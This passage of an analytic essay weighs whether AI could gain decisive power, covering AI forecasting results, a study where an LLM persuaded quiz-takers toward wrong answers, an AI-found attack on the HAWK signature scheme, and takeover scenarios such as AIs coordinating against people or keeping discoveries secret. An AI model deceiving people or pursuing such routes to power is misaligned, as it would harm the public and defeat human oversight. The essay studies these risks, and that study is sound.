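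The gap on ForecastBench closed within a year. In May 2026, Metaculus's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Extending the trend from October 2025 had put parity in November 2026. Cassi AI's system, which ranked first, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about events without close precedents.

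In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. It also says that with so many systems entered, one could beat the human score by luck. The institute acknowledges that its estimate of human accuracy gets less reliable over time, and says its results fit AI being equal to humans better than AI being superior.

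Live competition avoids relying on an old human baseline. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, which had hundreds of entrants. It also reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is a poor guide to what such systems usually earn. The company FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

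*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as they worded it, has not clearly failed, because matching the best people is different from meaningfully outperforming them. The evidence counts more against their reason for it, which is that people are near the limit of what anyone can predict. If that were true, AI should level off at about human accuracy, and there is no sign of that yet.

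Even if AI forecasters were only as accurate as human ones, they would have an advantage in speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A government or company could use such a system to forecast thousands of questions that no team of superforecasters would have time for.

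To choose between plans, though, a strategist must predict what would happen if it carried out each one, as well as what will happen anyway. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts interviewed for the post thought the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

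A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a planner. Suppose that voters usually turn to the opposition during a recession. A forecaster who learns only that the opposition will win should then expect a weaker economy, even if the opposition's policies would do no harm. Someone deciding how to vote needs to know how an opposition victory would affect the economy, which is harder to work out. The strategising superpower depends on predicting the effects of actions in this way, and AI has yet to show the same success at it.

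### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. That condition matters because participants in many persuasion studies are asked to do very little. In one set of tests Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Neither test shows that an AI could persuade a guard to open a door. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, remarking that great intelligence is of little use in getting a dog to give up a bone.

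A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, came closer to the right kind of test. Participants took an online quiz and earned more for correct answers. A persuader, either a person working for a bonus or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. About 68% of the time, participants chose the answer the model argued for, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. When the model argued for a wrong answer, participants who followed it earned less.

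*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and says both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already false or soon will be. The quiz does not establish this for the prediction about persuasion. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but were not trained professionals. The participants risked only small sums, and they were mistaken about the facts rather than willing to act knowingly against their interests. A person who accepts a stranger's wrong answer to a trivia question may still refuse to hand over a password.

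The experiment is better evidence about large-scale deception, where success with any particular person matters less. But an eight-point advantage over human persuaders is far short of Bostrom's superpower, which would require more persuasive ability than everyone else combined.

### An attack on HAWK

AI's clearest successes have come in hacking and technology research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or program comes from its claimed source. HAWK's designers intended it to remain secure even against quantum computers. It was a candidate for a United States government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

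Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Several copies worked together after reading the published research. One copy abandoned the key idea too soon, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. A researcher at the company, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, gave some general direction.

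The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that anyone who can find the shortest vector in certain lattices (regular grids of points) can recover the secret key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the lattice has 129 dimensions. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking that version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it is expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the old estimate, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years.

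The attack was a remarkable return on $100,000 of thinking, and it had a practical effect. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the day after Anthropic published the attack.

The attack gave nobody access to any system, since HAWK was not yet in use. It also did not break the larger versions meant for real use, because the work required still grows exponentially with key size. HAWK-512 leads to a lattice with about twice as many dimensions, and if doubling the dimensions squares the work, the same server would need more than a hundred million years. Users could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but that would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The attack applies only to HAWK, so it gave Anthropic no advantage against other signature schemes.

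The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. Human researchers were not far behind. In June, one group had published a different attack on HAWK that depended on unproven assumptions. Saarinen used AI to test it and found that it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a very small version of HAWK, but in none of 51 attempts on a version twice the size. Cong Ling, a member of the group, wrote that AI had outpaced the group at both finding and checking an attack.

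Checking a result can take much longer than finding it. The HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. But in the same project, the model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

The case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. The model found the weakness, but HAWK lost its place because Anthropic told its designers, published the result and left the decision to people. A system that kept such a discovery secret could do more with it. If HAWK had been in wide use and the attack had worked at full size, anyone who had the attack could have forged the signatures computers use to recognise genuine software updates.

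Defenders can use the same ability first. Designers can have AI search a new scheme for weaknesses before anyone depends on it, and as Saarinen points out, AI can't find bugs that aren't there. But the search helps only if defenders find and fix the flaws in time, so old systems that nobody maintains would remain exposed.

### Power without a single winner

Many AI systems might take over together, even if none of them had a decisive advantage over the others, much as humans control the fate of gorillas without having a single ruler or a common plan. This reply gives up Bostrom's single winner, but a takeover remains possible. It does require the systems to work together against people, and those from rival companies might interfere with one another instead, as with Schneider's "megasystems".

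People might also give AI power voluntarily. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible company board would trust an AI executive whose strategy it could not understand. But boards can compare results without understanding the strategy behind them. If companies run by AI earned more for several years, investors would press other companies to do the same. A system with a long public record of accurate forecasts could gain influence in the same way.

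Narayanan and Kapoor describe part of this process themselves. They write that if a person must approve every decision an AI makes, either the approval becomes a formality or a less cautious competitor wins. They propose monitoring, audits and automatic limits, which cost less than constant approval. They expect companies to want these because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they expect regulation to help where markets fail, as it did with food and aviation safety.

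Those are reasonable expectations for ordinary business. But their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis, and they accept that a company could become so powerful that its mistakes would cause much else to fail too. These exceptions matter a great deal to premise 5. Armies can override almost every other check on power, and a government that fears losing a war has more reason than a shop or an airline to remove humans from decisions.

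A lead in only a few fields might also be enough for a catastrophe, as with the decisive tasks discussed earlier. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biology as the most concrete case. An AI that helped someone make a dangerous virus would not need to forecast elections, run a company or persuade a nation. But the power to destroy is different from dominance, because a pandemic could kill a large part of humanity without giving anyone control over the survivors. An AI that caused one might also lose the workers who keep its power stations running. Stopping an order for dangerous genetic material would not require outthinking the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main protection at the point where someone tries to buy the ingredients.
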